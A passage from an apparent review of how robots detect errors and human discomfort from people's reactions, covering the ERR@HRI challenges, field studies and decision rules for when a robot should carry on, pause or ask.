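A kitchen robot will work around people its makers never filmed. Most of the detectors described so far learned from a few dozen people, in one room and with one kind of robot, so their scores are a poor guide to how well they would work with new people in a kitchen. Since 2024, a series of public competitions called ERR@HRI has tested detectors on people who were absent from the training data, and other researchers have watched people react to a robot outside the laboratory. People react a great deal to robots' physical errors, but standard models do only a little better than chance at recognising the reactions of people they weren't trained on.

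### What a fair test needs

A fair test keeps the people in the training data out of the test data. The comfortability model from the iCub interviews lost most of its advantage over guessing when it was tested on new people, which is a common result. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, measured the effect with a neckband that carries two infrared cameras pointing up at the wearer's chin. Thirty people wore it while they watched 30 short videos, and an ordinary webcam filmed them too. A third of the videos showed robots failing, a third showed humans failing, and in the rest nothing went wrong.

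Models trained on some viewers and tested on others classified 61% of samples correctly using facial movements, gaze and head pose from the webcam, and 66% using the neckband. Always answering "nothing wrong" would have been correct about 58% of the time. When the researchers instead trained a model on 5% of one viewer's data and tested it on most of the rest, accuracy rose to 79% with the webcam and 85% with the neckband.

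Part of that rise is probably real, since people react differently. But the researchers chose the 5% at random. Each viewer contributed about 3,600 frames, so 5% is about 180, or an average of six per video. The model may therefore have trained on a few moments of almost every video, and it could have learned how the viewer was sitting during a particular lawnmower crash. Withholding whole videos from training would be a stricter test.

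*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports even higher figures for models trained on single participants, which detected errors with an average accuracy of 93.5% across 26 people. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the models on anyone new. The results are therefore relevant to a robot that spends years with one household and can learn its members' habits, but not to a street robot that meets most people only once.

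The choice of score matters as much as the choice of people. If something is wrong 17% of the time, a detector that never reports a problem has an accuracy of 83%. Researchers therefore often use macro F1, which calculates the F1 score once for problems and once for unproblematic moments, and averages the two:

macro F1 = (F1 for problems + F1 for the rest) / 2.

The silent detector's F1 is 0 for problems and 0.91 for the rest, so its macro F1 is about 0.45. A detector that guesses at random, flagging problems as often as they occur, scores about 0.5. Another common measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problem a higher score than a randomly chosen unproblematic moment. Random guessing again gives 0.5.

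To find out how well the detector would work in everyday use, which neither number measures, researchers have to run it on continuous recordings and count how many problems it catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

### The ERR@HRI challenges

The organisers of each ERR@HRI challenge release labelled recordings, hold back recordings of other people as a test set, and score the models that teams submit. They also publish a fairly standard baseline model for the teams to beat.

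*ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of a robot that led employees through positive-psychology exercises at their workplace over four weeks. Twenty-three employees agreed to share processed data from 89 sessions, about 700 minutes in all. Two annotators marked the robot's mistakes, such as interrupting or failing to answer, and "user awkwardness", when the employee looked confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable. Awkwardness is the closest label to discomfort in the series, but it records only what annotators could see, and the Hertfordshire slider study suggests that observers miss a lot.

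Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, studied conversations with machines that run on large language models. The data cover almost 16 hours and 42 people, some talking to a social robot and others to a voice assistant, on subjects that included desert survival, medical self-diagnosis and a day trip in Edinburgh. One task was to detect errors from the system's perspective, meaning departures from what its designers intended. The other was to detect errors from the user's perspective. Annotators identified these by looking for moments when the user cut in to correct the machine, which is much closer to an explicit command than to an involuntary reaction such as a flinch.

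In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) gave teams raw webcam video, where earlier teams had received only measurements extracted from recordings. The challenge used two datasets. In the Bystander Affect Detection dataset, 45 people watched up to 46 videos, 40 in which a robot or a person failed at something and six in which nothing went wrong. The models had to tell from a viewer's face whether the video showed a failure. In the Bad Idea dataset, 29 people watched scenes that stopped before the outcome and said whether they expected things to end well or badly. The models had to infer each viewer's answer, whether or not it was correct, from about two seconds of video.

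| Year | What the model had to detect | People in the test set | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Robot mistakes | 5 | Macro F1 0.54 |
| 2024 | User awkwardness | 5 | Macro F1 0.57 |
| 2024 | Either of these | 5 | Macro F1 0.42 |
| 2025 | Errors from the system's perspective | 5 | AUC 0.59 |
| 2025 | Users cutting in to correct the machine | 5 | AUC 0.70 |
| 2026 | A viewer watching a failure | 9 | Macro F1 0.502 |
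| 2026 | A viewer expecting a bad outcome | 6 | AUC 0.564 |

Each test set has so few people that one unusually expressive or impassive person could shift any of these scores. Baselines also aren't meant to be the best possible models. Still, only the 0.70 score is far from chance, and it comes from the task in which users openly objected.

Three teams submitted models in 2024, and one describes its difficulties in Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster (2024), *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data*. The models that reached the highest accuracy and macro F1 during development did so by predicting "no problem" almost all the time. On the test set, one of these had an accuracy of 82% for robot mistakes and a macro F1 of 0.46, almost exactly what a detector that never reports a mistake would get. When the team changed the training to give mistakes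 more weight, accuracy fell to 59% and macro F1 rose only to 0.52. For awkwardness, one of the team's models beat the baseline on accuracy (77% against 73%), but all three of its models fell short of the baseline on macro F1. The competition ranked entries on accuracy and macro F1 together, which gave some credit to a detector that would be useless in a robot.

The winning entry that year, *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, combined several fast classifiers. It relied heavily on data about who spoke when, while posture data made it worse. Interruptions and missing answers are visible in the timing of speech, so the winner may have recognised some mistakes from what the robot did, without needing the person's reaction. That is useful for designers, because a robot can monitor its own timing without a camera on anyone's face, but it remains unclear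 whether facial data contributed much.

The 2025 results are the most informative about false alarms because Cao and colleagues also ran their baselines over the test sessions as if they were live. The model for system errors detected 39.5% of them and raised 163 false alarms. The model for user corrections detected 29% and raised 97. These percentages are consistent with 34 of 86 errors and nine of 31 corrections, so there were about five false alarms for every correct one in the first task and eleven in the second. If the test sessions were of average length, the first model raised a false alarm about once a minute.

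The second model's window-by-window accuracy was 97%, but only 3.3% of the windows contained a correction, so a detector that never flagged one would also have scored about 97%. These users were also showing their dissatisfaction openly by interrupting the machine to correct it, and the model's inputs included a numerical summary of their words. Two teams beat the baselines, but the baselines left a lot of room for improvement.

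The 2026 score of 0.502 for spotting failures is at chance level. The test set had 283 clips of people watching failures and 43 of people watching uneventful videos. The baseline's F1 was 0.892 for the first kind and 0.113 for the second. Those scores fit a model that answered "no failure" for 28 clips and was correct on four of them. On average, 28 clips chosen at random would also include about four of people watching uneventful videos.

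The data made this outcome likely. Since 87% of the training clips showed people watching failures, a model could do well while ignoring the face, even though the organisers gave the rarer clips extra weight. Each failure clip is also labelled "failure" throughout, including the seconds before anything goes wrong, when the viewer has nothing to react to. On average, the baseline gave its first correct "failure" answer 8.8% of the way through a clip, or 1.4 seconds into a typical 15.5-second clip. That is probably too early for most of the failures to have happened.

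Raw video adds a further difficulty because a network has to learn what a face is doing while lighting, camera angle and background vary from home to home, and 36 people are few to learn that from. In the neckband study, the model using raw webcam frames was also close to chance, at 51.5% accuracy, although Parreira and colleagues had cut out the moments before each failure. The models that started from measured facial movements did better. With small datasets, it seems wise to first extract facial movements with software already trained on other data.

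Class imbalance can't explain the low score for anticipated outcomes, because viewers expected good and bad endings about equally often. An AUC of 0.564 means that, given one viewer who expected a bad ending and one who didn't, the model would rank them correctly about 56% of the time. The clips are very short, and a person can expect a bad ending without visibly reacting. The task still deserves more work, because a robot that could recognise this expectation might stop before the failure.

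Three teams submitted valid models in 2026, and each beat the baseline in at least one track. Parreira and colleagues do not report the teams' scores, so it is unclear how far the best models now are from chance.

### A coffee robot's customers

The study of the coffee robot in the university hallway shows how people react when nobody has asked them to sit in front of a camera and watch. Stiber and colleagues recorded 39 interactions there, 211 minutes in all. People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, but this isn't a detector's hit rate, because the coders knew when each error had happened and counted anything people did in response, including leaning in for a better view. A detector has to infer the error from the behaviour.

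Most people probably reacted sooner than the average delay of about 19 seconds before the first reaction suggests. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, nearly twice the average. Because a delay can't be less than zero, a spread that large implies that a few very slow reactions pulled the average up. Some customers were looking at their phones or talking to friends and may have noticed the error only when the cup came out wrong.

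The researchers report behaviour during errors as a share of the 43 errors and behaviour at other times as a share of the 39 interactions, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. People smiled during 60% of errors, and they smiled at other times in 62% of interactions. But a first reaction lasted about nine seconds and an interaction more than five minutes, so people had far more time to smile outside errors than during them. Smiling may therefore be a better sign of error than the similar percentages suggest.

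If people smiled just once in each of the 24 interactions with a smile outside an error, they smiled about 30 times as often per minute while reacting to errors as they did otherwise. If they smiled ten times in each, the ratio would still be about three. The researchers counted interactions that contained smiles, not individual smiles, so the true ratio can't be calculated. A smile may be better evidence that something has happened than the two percentages suggest, but it is still poor evidence of whether the person liked what happened.

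Grimacing and freezing appeared only with errors, so they are fairly trustworthy signs of an error when they occur. The true rate of grimacing without an error could still be as high as about 7%, because there were only 39 interactions in which to see one. Both reactions are also uncommon, and a robot that waited for a grimace would have missed 34 of the 43 errors.

Physical help was the most common behaviour that appeared only with errors. People reached in to help the robot in 44% of errors, for instance by getting a cup for it. A reaching hand is much easier to detect than a grimace, and it also shows where the problem is. The robot treated hands only as a safety hazard, so it paused, asked the person to move their hand, and then resumed its task. Because it couldn't recognise help, some of this help caused further errors.

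Being in a group changed people's behaviour more than anything else. Thirteen of the interactions involved groups of two to seven people. Groups said something informative, beyond the fact that an error had occurred, about 22 of the 23 errors they encountered, while people on their own did so for three of 20. Groups also talked far more about things unrelated to the robot, at about four sentences a minute compared with one every ten minutes for people on their own. Groups produced about three irrelevant sentences for every two informative ones, whereas lone customers said very little, but most of it was relevant. A detector tuned on groups would rely on people explaining the problem to each other, so it would work poorly for someone alone, such as the woman by the stove.

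The robot's novelty wore off quickly. People filmed it in 44% of interactions, but of the seven who came back, five stopped filming and three began to walk away or look at their phones while it worked. With only seven people, these fractions are rough, but they suggest that a detector trained in a robot's first week could work poorly for its users by the second month.

Repeated failure also changes how people react. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), 41 people in a laboratory and a hospital searched for medical items with the help of a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies. A hidden operator made the cart fail in its speech, timing, comprehension or directions. Over successive failures, people reported less confusion and more frustration. A system trained to detect confused faces may therefore miss more failures as its users grow frustrated.

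### What a face can reveal

*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* reports that people rarely show it when a robot errs in conversation, whereas the hallway results could suggest that they nearly always do. Forty people each had six scripted conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant remark. After replying to each utterance, people pressed a button to indicate whether it had been a mistake. The ground truth was therefore the users' own judgment, and they flagged 27% of about 2,600 exchanges.

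The best model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The method did not seem to be at fault, because the same kind of model reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people who looked unmistakably confused. The researchers then showed 17 raters 20 of the exchanges without sound. The raters were right 56% of the time, whereas always answering "no mistake" would have been right 70% of the time. They agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

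Several differences from the hallway may account for this. The coders there could hear the customers and see the robot, while the raters saw only the face and upper body, without sound. The customers wanted coffee, whereas nothing depended on the recipes. The button may also have made facial protest unnecessary, since it gave people another way to object and the robot never responded to their expressions. Some participants may have hidden their reactions out of politeness. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it establishes that people can notice a mistake and be willing to report it without showing anything a stranger would recognise.

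Whether the reading holds across people and settings bears on the dispute between Ekman and Barrett over how regular facial expressions are. Most research on facial-expression software relies on Ekman's view in practice, because it sorts faces into a few basic emotions. Such software can reach 96.8% accuracy, but that figure comes from collections of strong, prototypical expressions that people seldom make in daily life.

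Barrett and four colleagues set out the opposing case in a 2019 review. They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than expected by chance. But people also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating. Neither a scowl nor its absence therefore establishes whether someone is angry.

Researchers who think expressions are more consistent have responded with larger samples and finer categories. In 2021, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and that about 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary local customs, but weaker evidence about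 feelings, because the study linked faces to situations and did not ask the people in the videos how they felt.

For a robot, the two positions differ fairly little in practice. On either view, a scowl is some evidence, and its meaning depends on the context. The robot with the pan needs to estimate how likely the woman is to object to what it is doing, and it can do this without deciding whether she is afraid or annoyed. A third family of theories, appraisal theories, fits this purpose best. They treat emotion as the result of people evaluating events, for instance by whether an event helps or hinders their goals. A robot that knows someone wants to finish a sentence is more likely to interpret their frown correctly when it interrupts.

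Even a detector that works well on average may fail particular groups of people. None of the three ERR@HRI papers gives separate scores for different cultures or for autistic or disabled people, and their test sets of five to nine people are too small for such scores to mean much. There are larger efforts on related problems, such as MultiMediate's *Engagement Estimation Leaderboard*, which ranks models that estimate how engaged people are. It has included a cross-cultural challenge since 2025 and children interacting with a robot since 2026. The same design would suit a test of discomfort.

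A system's readings of discomfort need to be tested across different people. Parkinson's disease can leave a face almost motionless. Autistic people may express themselves in ways that non-autistic observers misread, and some deliberately mask their reactions to fit in. A system that expects typical reactions will tend to classify these people as content, however they feel.

Studies can also exclude people before the test begins. Parreira and colleagues left five of their 30 participants out of the neckband analysis, two of them because large earrings disturbed the image and one because of erratic head movement during calibration. Stiber's pasta-box study left two people out of the training data because their faces had shown no reaction. These exclusions are understandable in early research, but a household robot would have to work with people like these too.

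Fitting the detector to one person would help with many of these differences, but somebody has to label when that person was or was not uncomfortable. People who hide their discomfort out of politeness may be the least willing to provide those labels.

### Vision-language models as readers of reactions

A vision-language model takes in images or video together with text and replies in sentences. It can therefore consider the task and the surroundings as well as the face, as critics of conventional emotion software have asked. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) tested two such models, both versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, on people working with robots.

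They began with 36 clips of people passing objects to and from a robot while building and painting a bird feeder. Sixty online annotators described the emotions they saw in a sentence or two, and the models received the same instruction. For comparison, the researchers combined a conventional facial-emotion classifier with an object detector, which produced lists such as "neutral person, scissors, chair". They converted each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

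similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The two Gemini models scored 0.860 and 0.852 against the annotators' descriptions, and the conventional system scored 0.771.

These scores measure closeness to the annotators' descriptions, not the percentage of correct answers. A bare list of words already scores 0.771, so the useful part of the scale must be narrow. The researchers also made one of the Gemini models answer in the conventional system's format, choosing one emotion from a list of seven and naming a few objects. Its objects were then reliably closer to the annotators' descriptions than the conventional system's, but its emotions were not (0.808 compared with 0.799). So the model's advantage seems to come more from describing what the person is doing than from reading the face better. Such descriptions could still prevent a robot from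 mistaking concentration for anger.

The researchers also scored how positive each description was, on a scale from −1 to 1, and these results are more worrying for anyone who wants to detect discomfort. The conventional system's descriptions were on average 0.43 more negative than the annotators', which fits the complaint that such software mistakes concentration for displeasure. The Gemini models' descriptions were more positive than the annotators', by 0.46 and 0.58. Hong and colleagues regard this as better alignment because the annotators mostly saw neutral or positive states. But the Gemini models' scores were at least as far from the annotators', and they erred in the direction that hides discomfort. In one awkward handover, an annotator noticed concern and slight anxiety, while one Gemini model described the same person as serious and neutral.

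The second experiment compared a model's descriptions with people's own accounts. Forty people packed bags of sweets with a wheeled service robot that was made to stop too far away on some deliveries. After each delivery, they described what they were feeling, and Gemini described what it could see. The similarity was 0.693, well below the 0.860 for onlookers' descriptions. The size of the drop means little, because the two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of text, and people wrote down their feelings only afterwards. But a drop is consistent with the slider study, in which people reported much more discomfort than observers could see. A model that learns to describe scenes as an onlooker would may also miss the discomfort that onlookers miss.

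Hong and colleagues did not measure how many upset people the model detected or how often it raised a false alarm, so their results can't be compared with the ERR@HRI scores. Two 2025 benchmarks, HRIBench and the Human-Robot Social Interaction dataset, test how well models perceive people and reason about social situations around robots, but neither focuses on detecting failures. An obvious next step would be to give a current model the recipe conversations with audio and the robot's script. If it then agreed with the users' button presses, the earlier model would have failed because it lacked context, but if it still disagreed, the users had probably shown nothing to detect.

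Slow replies limit what such a model can do for now. In the delivery experiment, the cloud service took 6.8 seconds to reply. In that time, a robot moving at half a metre per second would have carried a hot pan 3.4 metres. Newer models may reply faster, but until they do, Hong and colleagues see a use for the current ones between actions, when the robot has time to change how it makes its next delivery.

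## Choosing whether to carry on, pause or ask

A robot has to choose what to do even when it can't read a person well. When the woman leans back from the pan and the detector flags her, the robot can carry on, stop, or ask her whether anything is wrong. The best choice depends on how likely a real problem is and how bad each mistake would be. A robot can sensibly act on a detector that is wrong most of the time if stopping is safe and causes little disruption.

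### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that something is wrong in 2% of the moments the detector examines. This share is the base rate. Suppose also that the detector has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which is better than most of the detectors described so far manage with strangers. Over 1,000 moments, the counts would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | 16 | 4 |
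| Nothing is wrong | 98 | 882 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are correct, so an alarm is right about 14% of the time. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false alarm rate f,

P(problem | alarm) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

The figure is low because unproblematic moments outnumber the others by 49 to one, so even 10% of them is a lot. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that few warnings are followed by one, even when the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

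Error rates in experiments are a poor guide to error rates in everyday use. The hallway coffee robot made an error about every five minutes, but Stiber and colleagues had planted some of those errors. *Flexible Robot Error Detection Using Natural Human Responses for Effective HRI* (Stiber, 2024) cites an estimate that deployed robots make a significant error every few hours. If the pasta-box detector caught every error and still raised one false alarm every two minutes, about 29% of its alarms would be right with a robot that failed every five minutes, but under 1% would be right with a robot that failed every four hours.

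Discomfort may be more common than error, since a robot can do its job correctly and still unsettle someone. But none of these studies measured how often people feel uneasy around a robot at home, so the 2% is only an illustration.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of pausing when nothing is wrong, and H the harm that a pause would prevent when something is. If the probability of a problem is p, carrying on costs pH on average and pausing costs (1 − p)C. Pausing is therefore the better choice when

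p > C / (C + H).

If the harm is twenty times as bad as a needless pause, the robot should pause when the probability of a problem is above 1/21, or about 5%. It should therefore pause after an alarm that is right 14% of the time. If a needless pause counts as 1 unit of harm, carrying on after an alarm causes 2.8 units on average and pausing causes 0.86. When the detector raises no alarm, the probability of a problem is only about 0.5%, so the robot should keep going.

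By this rule, even weak detectors can be useful. The two baselines in the 2025 ERR@HRI challenge raised about five and eleven false alarms for each correct one, so about 17% and 8% of their alarms were right. Both figures are above the 5% needed when carrying on does twenty times as much harm as an interruption. However, those detectors monitored conversations, where the difference in harm is rarely that large. If the pasta-box detector were used in a home with one robot error an hour, about 3% of its alarms would be right, and pausing would be worthwhile only if carrying on did more than thirty times as much harm as a pause.

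How heavily to weigh possible harm against the inconvenience of a pause is a judgement, and it should depend on the task and the person. Handling boiling water justifies far more caution than handling a folded towel, and a pause is more inconvenient for someone in a hurry.

### What a question adds

Once the robot has stopped, it can ask whether everything is all right. Suppose people answer correctly 95% of the time, whether or not there is a problem. They would report a problem in about 15.2 of the 16 real cases and about 4.9 of the 98 false alarms. A report of a problem raises the probability that there is one from 14% to about 76%. If the person says everything is fine, the probability falls to 0.9%, which is lower than it was before the alarm.

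Asking has a downside too, so the robot should ask only when the answer could change what it does next. Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking, 3 for taking the pan back to the counter unnecessarily, and 20 for continuing despite a real problem. Let p be the probability of a real problem, and assume for simplicity that the answer is always right. Asking is then better than continuing when 20p > 1, and better than taking the pan back when 3(1 − p) > 1. The robot should therefore continue when p is below 5%, ask when p is between 5% and 67%, and take the pan back when p is higher. Less reliable answers would narrow the range in which asking is best.

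*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived two thresholds of this kind for LookOut, an assistant that read a user's email and estimated whether they wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) had already derived the two thresholds for a doctor's similar choice between leaving a patient alone, ordering a test and starting treatment.

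LookOut users could set the thresholds themselves. That would also make sense for a household robot, but a passer-by can't adjust a robot they meet in the street. If a user didn't answer LookOut's question, the assistant waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This is reasonable for a calendar assistant, but a robot holding a hot pan shouldn't take silence as permission to continue, because the person nearby may not have heard the question or may be too frightened to reply.

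### A robot arm that pauses and asks

The robot arm that helped people build a bench and pack boxes pauses and asks how the task is going when the user's face suggests an error and the arm has moved within the last three seconds. Stiber and colleagues' system also listens for spoken reactions, using the language model GPT-4 to classify each remark as a request, an explicit error report, an answer to the robot, a reaction to a possible error, or irrelevant. "You missed it" counts as a reaction to a possible error because it doesn't establish that the robot made a mistake, so the system again checks for recent movement before pausing the arm and asking about the task.

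A second language model writes the question without mentioning errors, so that users don't come to think of the robot as error-prone. If the user confirms an error, the robot apologises and carries out a pre-programmed recovery. If the user says nothing is wrong, the system raises the threshold for facial reactions, then gradually lowers it again. Users can also report an error at any time, and the robot then apologises and recovers without asking the question first.

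The movement check is a simple way to exclude reactions to other things, but it works only for a robot that is often still. If a kitchen robot moved all evening, almost every reaction would pass the check, including the woman's frown at her phone. The check also suits a dropped object better than a stalled robot. One of the planned errors in the packing task was a seven-second halt with earbuds in the gripper. A user who began to look puzzled four seconds into the halt would have reacted too late to pass the check. Slow reactions are also a problem because the arm may have started another action by the time someone reacts.

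To test the system, the researchers randomly assigned 28 people to two groups of 14. One group worked with the full system. The other worked with the same robot, but it responded only to errors that people reported aloud. Each task included two planned errors. Besides the halt, the arm failed to grasp a pipe, picked up the wrong pipe, and put a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. The average delays before detection, in seconds, were:

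| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken reports only | 11.22 | 6.74 |
| Full system, all detections | 8.98 | 4.78 |
| Full system, implicit detections | 7.70 | 5.44 |
| Full system, spoken reports | 9.77 | 4.04 |

The full system was about two seconds faster in both tasks. Implicit signs accounted for 38.5% of its detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing. Those percentages are consistent with about ten detections in assembly and 14 in packing, which is little evidence about implicit signs in particular. In packing, most of the implicit detections came from faces, although the face model was trained only on assembly work.

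People using the full system also seemed to report errors aloud sooner, and Stiber and colleagues suggest that the robot's questions encouraged them to speak up. The difference could also come from how the system recorded errors, because it logged each one only under the route that detected it first. If someone was slow to speak, the face detector often caught the error first, and their late report was left out of the average for spoken reports. That would make spoken reports look faster even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The difference in spoken reports during the assembly task is also less certain than the paper suggests. The researchers report a p-value of 0.038, but the two-tailed test they say they used gives about 0.07 for their test statistic.

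The delays also cover different steps. The delay for a face ends when the software flags a possible error, before the robot has asked its question and heard the answer. A person who says that the nuts are in the wrong box has already told the robot what to fix. The question and answer could easily take up the two seconds that reading the face saves in assembly. Pausing earlier still matters for a moving pan, but much less when the robot has only picked up the wrong pipe.

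The researchers measured delay and the share of user-reported errors that the system detected, which was 100% for the full system in both tasks, but they did not count false alarms. A robot that stopped every few seconds to ask how things were going would probably also detect 100% of errors, with little delay. The paper mentions that false alarms triggered some questions and that people took them well, but without a count it is impossible to calculate what share of alarms were correct or how often a household would have to answer the robot. The study does show that the whole chain can run live with people the system had not encountered before, and that they like the result. Median satisfaction with how the robot handled errors was 6.25 out of 7 with the full system and 5 with the other.

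### Milder responses than stopping

A robot can also slow down, back away, or hesitate before it speaks. These responses are less disruptive than a full stop, so they make sense at lower probabilities of a problem. Suppose that slowing down is a quarter as disruptive as a needless pause and prevents half of the harm, and that the harm is still twenty times as bad as a needless pause. The robot should then slow down when the probability of a problem is between about 2.4% and 7%, and stop above that. It should still stop after the 14% alarm, but a weaker sign, such as a brief glance at the pan, might justify only a slower approach.

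Slowing down also gives the robot time to take a second reading. If that reading were independent of the first, another alarm would raise the probability from 14% to about 57%. The true gain would be smaller because consecutive readings of one person are not independent. For example, a woman squinting into the sun will probably still be squinting a second later. A different kind of cue would add more than another look at the same face.

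In *Managing Human-Robot Engagement with Forecasts and… um… Hesitations* (2014), Bohus and Horvitz tested a graded policy in conversation. Their small humanoid robot stood by the lifts in a Microsoft building and gave people directions. It often had trouble telling whether someone was leaving, because a person who turns to look where the robot is pointing moves much like one who is about to walk away. The robot could therefore say goodbye to someone who was staying or keep talking to someone who was leaving.

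The robot estimated the probability that each person would leave within five seconds. If the probability was low, the robot spoke its next line, and if it was very high, the robot ended the conversation. In between, the robot hesitated, which gave it time to see what the person did next. At the lower end of this range it said "So…" or "Let's see…" and held out an arm, and at the upper end it stayed silent. If the person stayed and more than two seconds had passed, it said "Sorry!" and went on.

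Over 19 days, the robot used one of four policies, chosen at random, in each of 509 conversations. An annotator then judged how each conversation ended. In most of the conversations that ended badly, the robot tried to continue while people were walking away.

| Policy | Costly ending | Acceptable ending | Ended too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 47.4% | 40.6% | 12.0% |
| Simple rule with hesitations | 40.7% | 47.2% | 12.2% |
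| Forecast | 41.6% | 41.6% | 16.8% |
| Forecast with hesitations | 22.7% | 60.2% | 17.2% |

Together, the forecast and the hesitations halved the number of bad endings, though neither helped much alone. The forecast improved the timing of the hesitations, and hesitating gave the robot something harmless to do while it was uncertain. The annotator could hear the hesitations and so had some idea which policy was in use, but this seems unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

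The hesitations sometimes caused problems. The annotator considered 81% of them acceptable, excluding one conversation that the robot had misjudged from the start. Some of the rest interrupted people or delayed an answer they expected immediately. A few people who were already leaving heard "So…", turned round and stopped. Leaving a conversation is also easier to observe than discomfort, because a camera soon shows whether the person has gone, whereas the kitchen robot may never get evidence of whether the woman was uneasy.

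### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The pause rule assumes that a stopped robot is safe, but a robot holding a hot pan may not be. The woman leans back when the pan is near her, so if the robot stops at once, it keeps the pan close to her while it waits. She might bump into it as she stands up, and the sudden stop could spill the oil. If the robot takes three seconds to recognise her reaction, it may already have passed her and could stop beside someone else.

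Suppose a needless stop next to her carries a penalty of 5 instead of 1, and stopping prevents only half of the harm, 10 instead of 20. The threshold rises from about 5% to 33%, so an alarm that is right 14% of the time no longer justifies freezing there. The robot still shouldn't continue as if nothing had happened. It could move the pan slowly away from her to a clear surface, put it down, and then ask. For this it needs a safe stopping place it can reach from each point along the route, and designers should work these out before the pan leaves the stove.

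Self-driving taxis show what can go wrong when machines stop and ask. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from the company before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that stalled cars blocked traffic, and warned that hundreds of vehicles could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire.

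Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. In his view, the company couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service sooner. The cars were not responding to anyone's discomfort, but robots that ask for help when people flinch could have the same problem. Each request may be sensible by itself, but a single event, such as a fire alarm in a care home, could make every robot in the building stop and ask at once. A designer who considers only the effect of a single pause will miss this risk.

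### The cost of asking too often

In the opening example, the detector raised 114 alarms in 1,000 moments. If each moment lasts ten seconds, the robot would stop and ask about every minute and a half. Few people would keep such a robot, even though each pause passed the test. The hundredth interruption of an evening bothers people more than the first. Once a pause does more than about a sixth as much harm as it might prevent, an alarm that is right 14% of the time no longer justifies pausing.

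Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied how people feel about a robot that checks its understanding. Thirty-two people stocked a pretend grocery shelf and prepared a pretend injection for a critically ill patient. The robot confirmed each instruction before acting for half of them, and acted without confirming for the rest. Within each half, it understood some people and was made to misunderstand others.

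In the grocery task, people found the robot's confirmation questions tiring even when it had understood correctly. One participant "just wanted to press a skip button". Another worded instructions very precisely to try to avoid the questions. In the medical task, people welcomed the same checks, and some whose robot never asked for confirmation wished it would. When a robot acted on a wrong guess without asking, people had to notice the mistake and correct it themselves, and one began inventing ways to check what the robot had understood.

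These interviews are better evidence than the study's statistics. The ratings link confirmation with greater effort, but the statistical model gives the same tiny standard error, 0.002, for four different effects. That is implausible with only 32 people and probably means the software failed to fit the model properly.

Participants in the bench study, by contrast, liked the robot's questions even when nothing was wrong. This may be because they spent less than an hour with the robot, and it did make mistakes that they wanted it to fix. A question about how things are going is also less tedious than a request to confirm every instruction. Neither study followed people for weeks, when a harmless question would be most likely to become a nuisance.

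Too many questions also make the answers less useful. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore automated advice. Someone tired of a robot's questions may likewise answer without thinking. If answers were right only 80% of the time, an answer of "something is wrong" would raise the probability of a problem from 14% to about 40%, instead of 76%.

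The robot can avoid many questions by making small adjustments without comment. Passing a little further from the woman's chair takes a second or two and requires nothing from her. The robot can ask only when a mistake would be serious or when it can't tell which adjustment would help.

### When "it's fine" is not true

The calculation so far assumes that people with a real problem admit it as readily as people without one say that all is well. Politeness makes this doubtful. Suppose 40% of uncomfortable people say "it's fine" anyway. Then 6.4 of the 16 people with a real problem would give that answer, along with about 93 of the 98 without one. The probability of a problem after "it's fine" would be 6.4%, still above the 5% threshold. If more than about 31% of uncomfortable people hide their discomfort, the robot should stay cautious even after being told that all is well.

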